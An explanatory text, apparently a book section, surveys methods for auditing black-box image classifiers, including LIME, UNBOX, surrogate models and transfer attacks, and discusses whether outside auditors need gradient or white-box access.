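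Queries can be enough when a model has few inputs. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted flaws in models that predict the outcome of a stroke from 25 clinical variables. With access only to the models' predictions, the language model GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A script whose programmers knew the kinds of flaw found all 24 flaws. Many of the language model's reports were doubtful, and 60% of the 1,089 that could be checked failed a test fixed in advance. Giving it the weights of two neural networks barely improved its descriptions of them, which reproduced 95.1% of the variation in the outputs with the weights and 94.7% without. But a model that classifies photographs has thousands of inputs, and the planted flaws were large and easy to name, such as an underestimated risk for one group of patients.

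### Missing scores, query limits and silent updates

Commercial interfaces often return less than a full list of class scores. In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues described two examples. Google Cloud Vision returned scores for only some of the top classes, and the scores did not add up to one. Google Photos showed labels without any scores.

LIME needs a score for "cat" on every masked image, and a partial list may not include one. If hiding the cat's face pushes "cat" off the list, the user has to guess the score. If the model returns only labels, the five queries on the cat photograph used earlier would return "cat" whenever the face is visible and another label whenever it is hidden. LIME would then give the face a coefficient of 1 and the body and grass coefficients of 0, the same scores as ReX.

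Rounding usually hides the effect of a small change to one pixel, but a tester can avoid this by changing many pixels together. In the two-halves classifier from the theory section, random changes of 0.03 to the pixels in half B typically move the score by about 0.034, which is large enough to show after rounding.

1,000 queries are enough for one LIME map at the default settings, but not for RISE, which needs 4,000 masks. The same number would be enough to compare the sensitivity of two halves of each of five images, at 200 queries per image.

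The provider may also change the model during the test. *HAPI* (2022), a record of predictions from commercial services, covers 63 combinations of a service and a test dataset. Performance changed between 2020 and 2022 in more than 60% of them, and confidence scores could change even when predictions did not. Two maps made months apart may therefore differ because the provider replaced the model. A tester can check for this by resending the same few images throughout the test.

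### UNBOX, a description in words

*UNBOX*, from March 2026, presents a method that describes what each class of a classifier responds to. It uses the class probabilities but no weights, gradients or training images. The search for one class works as follows:

1. A text-to-image model draws a picture from a short prompt, which starts as "a picture of a random object".
2. The classifier returns the probability of the target class for this picture.
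3. A program compares the probability with a moving average of earlier ones to see whether the prompt is improving. It also compares it with a threshold to decide how large the next edit should be.
4. One language-model agent suggests an edit, and a second rewrites the prompt in at most 20 words.
5. If the probability is high enough, the program draws a separate picture from each meaningful word in the prompt. It keeps the five words that produce the highest probabilities.

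For "dog sled", the words might include "husky" and "snow" as well as "sled". The search stops when the classifier predicts the target class for ten pictures in a row, or after 1,000 steps. Each step took about 15 seconds on two H100 graphics processors, so a search that runs all 1,000 steps for one class takes more than four hours.

The paper tests the method on 30 ImageNet classes, using ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT). It compares the five words with the class name, with keywords from automatic captions of training images, and with validation photographs. Two competing methods, CLIPDissect and WWW, label individual neurons and need both weights and images. A third, DEXTER, needs weights but no images. Higher scores mean a closer match. Each cell gives the ResNet-50 score first and the ViT score second.

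| Method | Access | Class name | Training captions | Validation photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPDissect | Weights and images | 0.77 / 0.27 | 0.73 / 0.30 | 0.85 / 0.36 |
| WWW | Weights and images | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.66 / 0.63 |
| DEXTER | Weights | 0.47 / 0.34 | 0.49 / 0.34 | 0.42 / 0.36 |
| *UNBOX* | Class probabilities | 0.64 / 0.49 | 0.63 / 0.45 | 0.56 / 0.43 |
| Random words | None | 0.03 / 0.03 | 0.03 / 0.03 | 0.03 / 0.03 |

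The query-only method did best on two of the three tests for ViT, while CLIPDissect did best on all three for ResNet-50. CLIPDissect and WWW had an advantage on the last test because they used the same validation photographs to produce their words. The choice of classes also seems to matter. On a subset of ten classes, the query-only method scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on all three measures.

A description can closely match the class name and still be unfaithful to the network. ResNet-50 often responded to water or marine animals when the target class was "snorkel", so an accurate description of the network would match the name less well. The text-to-image model can also make a description misleading. If it draws snow whenever the prompt mentions a husky, the classifier's response to the snow may be attributed to the word "husky".

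The method found known spurious features in Waterbirds, a dataset in which most land birds appear on land and most waterbirds on water. It produced "branch" for land birds and "water" for waterbirds. The researchers used these words to sort the training images into groups, then retrained a classifier to do well on its worst group. Accuracy on that group was 88.6%, compared with 62.6% after ordinary training and 89.9% when the true groups were known. The description step works without data, but fixing the classifier requires the training images and a model that the researchers can retrain.

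The paper reports no adversarial attacks, so it does not show whether the words are related to adversarial fragility. There is reason to doubt that they are, because the search works poorly when a classifier relies on textures or fine colour patterns, which are hard to describe in words. For "howler monkey", a class whose photographs often show dense foliage, the search may miss the visual evidence the classifier uses. A prompt is even less suited to specifying a checkerboard that changes each pixel value by 0.01.

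The method in *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) starts from a concept that the user names. It finds images containing the concept, masks the concept, and measures how the model's output changes. It can explain a single image, but only in terms of things that can be named and located. Gradient estimation doesn't need a name or a location, and *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) applies it to GPT-Vision.

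### Explaining a stand-in

An outsider can also train a second network to imitate the target, then apply white-box methods to the copy. Training a close copy can take few queries. In *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge* (2023), a copy of a commercial image-moderation service matched its output on 91.5% of test images after about 1,080 queries.

This agreement depends on the images used to measure it. Suppose a stand-in for the two-halves classifier has the target's weights in half A and zeros in half B, like the robust version described earlier. The stand-in's score matches the target's on every image in which half B has uniform brightness, but its gradient map would not show the target's fragile half. Adding random noise to the test images would reveal the difference.

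*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) distinguishes a copied model's accuracy from its fidelity, which is how well it agrees with the target on any input, including unusual ones. Higher fidelity makes attacks on the copy more likely to fool the target, but the paper argues that training a copy on the target's outputs is a poor way to achieve very high fidelity.

Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, measured how much of a network's adversarial fragility is inherited by a network trained to imitate it. They made adversarial images that fooled a ResNet-50 and tested them on several ResNet-18 networks. The images fooled independently trained ResNet-18s 44.2% of the time, and ResNet-18s trained to imitate the ResNet-50 48% to 52% of the time. In a similar test, attacks on an unrelated network did not fool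 imitators noticeably more often than independently trained networks, so the imitators had apparently inherited some of their teacher's specific weaknesses. The imitators' Grad-CAM maps also became more similar to the teacher's.

The increase is modest, and two of the three imitation methods used the teacher's internal features, which an outsider cannot see. When a ResNet-18 was trained to imitate a vision transformer, imitation did not clearly change how often the attacks transferred. An outsider usually does not know the target's architecture, so this case, in which the two architectures differ, may be more realistic.

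Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, trained more than 4,000 models and often found little extra similarity between student and teacher, even when both had the same architecture and starting weights. Where imitation had a substantial effect, students copied the teacher's mistakes disproportionately. That could help an auditor looking for mistakes, but the study measured them mainly on ordinary test inputs.

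Two models can also give the same answer for different reasons. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared eleven language models on yes-or-no questions, removing one sentence at a time from each prompt to see which sentences affected the answer. For a typical pair of models, one model's outputs accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's outputs, but its attributions accounted for only 45% of the variation in the other's attributions. These models had not been trained to imitate one another, and the gap narrowed or even reversed once the researchers took the correct answer into account. The result is still a reason not to treat agreement in outputs as agreement in explanations.

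The same caution applies to the simple surrogate that LIME fits around a single image. In one experiment, *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) found that a surrogate matched its target much less closely near the input being explained than across the whole neighbourhood. Adversarial perturbations stay close to the image, where such a surrogate may be least accurate.

A better test of shared fragility is whether attacks on the stand-in also fool the target. In *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022), attacks built with public models that had not been trained to imitate Google Cloud Vision changed the service's top label for 91% of 100 images, with a perturbation budget of 12 levels out of 255. This suggests that the public models and the service share some weakness, but not that a heat map of a public model would locate it. If the attacks had failed, the service could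 still have had weaknesses of its own.

### The case for more access

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need more than queries. Auditors cannot try every possible input, so their findings depend on which inputs they choose. If they see only the final answer, they also cannot tell whether it came from the model or from a filter around it. A model can even be built so that query-based explanations give a false account of it. White-box access lets auditors use gradient-based explanations and check them against the model's internal activity. Casper and colleagues warn that a weak audit may be worse than none, because it can create unjustified trust.

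For image classifiers, the evidence supports this argument more clearly for fragile patterns than for visible spurious features such as planted backgrounds. Mapping a fragile pattern pixel by pixel can take very many queries, while LIME found the visible features about as well as the input gradient did.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats queries as the minimum level of access. It points out that the same training data or code could have produced many different models, so inspecting the data or code cannot replace testing the deployed model. With queries, an auditor can also repeat the same test after the developer changes the architecture. Broader access could expose trade secrets or help someone exploit the model. The paper accepts that queries are not always enough, so it disagrees with Casper and colleagues less than their title suggests. Black-box access remains typical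 in outside evaluations, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

### Gradients without weights

A developer could run the backward pass on its own servers and send the auditor only the gradient. For an Inception V3 image, one request would replace the 268,204 queries that finite differences need. But gradients can reveal information about the model's weights. The two-halves classifier is linear, so a single gradient would reveal all of its weights. Each gradient from a deep network reveals less, but Casper and colleagues warn that some internal values could let a recipient reconstruct parameters.

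The developer could reduce this risk by adding up the absolute gradients in each region. For the two-halves classifier, these sums would still show the auditor that B is the more sensitive half, but an attacker would not learn which pixels to brighten and which to darken.

Casper and colleagues also describe giving auditors a mock model for developing tests, which the developer then runs on the real model. Auditors could also work at a secure site. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes on-site evaluation as preferable but unfeasible for now, so it examines technical safeguards for remote work. It lists gradient analysis and robustness testing among the evaluations that deeper access would allow. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) groups gradients with full white-box access, while its middle level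 includes activations and log-probabilities. These proposals concern general-purpose models, and schemes designed for image classifiers seem to be rare or absent.

*ExpProof* (2025), by Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, uses cryptography to let a company commit to one secret model and prove that it ran LIME correctly on that model, without revealing the weights. Producing a proof took at most 1.5 minutes for the neural networks tested, and checking it took 0.12 seconds. The experiments covered only random forests and fully connected networks, which are simpler than modern image classifiers. A valid proof also cannot correct LIME's own errors, such as the coefficient of zero for half B.

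### Testing from outside, repairing from inside

With the vendor's permission, a hospital could run query-based attacks on a sample of scans and record how often they change the result at each perturbation budget. The accuracy measured under these attacks is an upper bound on the classifier's robust accuracy, since a stronger attack might succeed where these failed. The hospital could then apply small random changes to one region at a time to see where the classifier is most sensitive. The hospital's report should include the altered scans, the budget, the number of queries and the dates, so that the vendor can reproduce the failures on the right version.

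Usually only the vendor can repair the model, although a customer with access to fine-tuning can attempt a limited repair by uploading new training images. The vendor can compute exact gradients at the reported scans, look for the pattern behind the failures, and retrain the classifier on attacked images. The hospital should then repeat the test on both old and new scans, because the retrained model may resist only the examples in the report.
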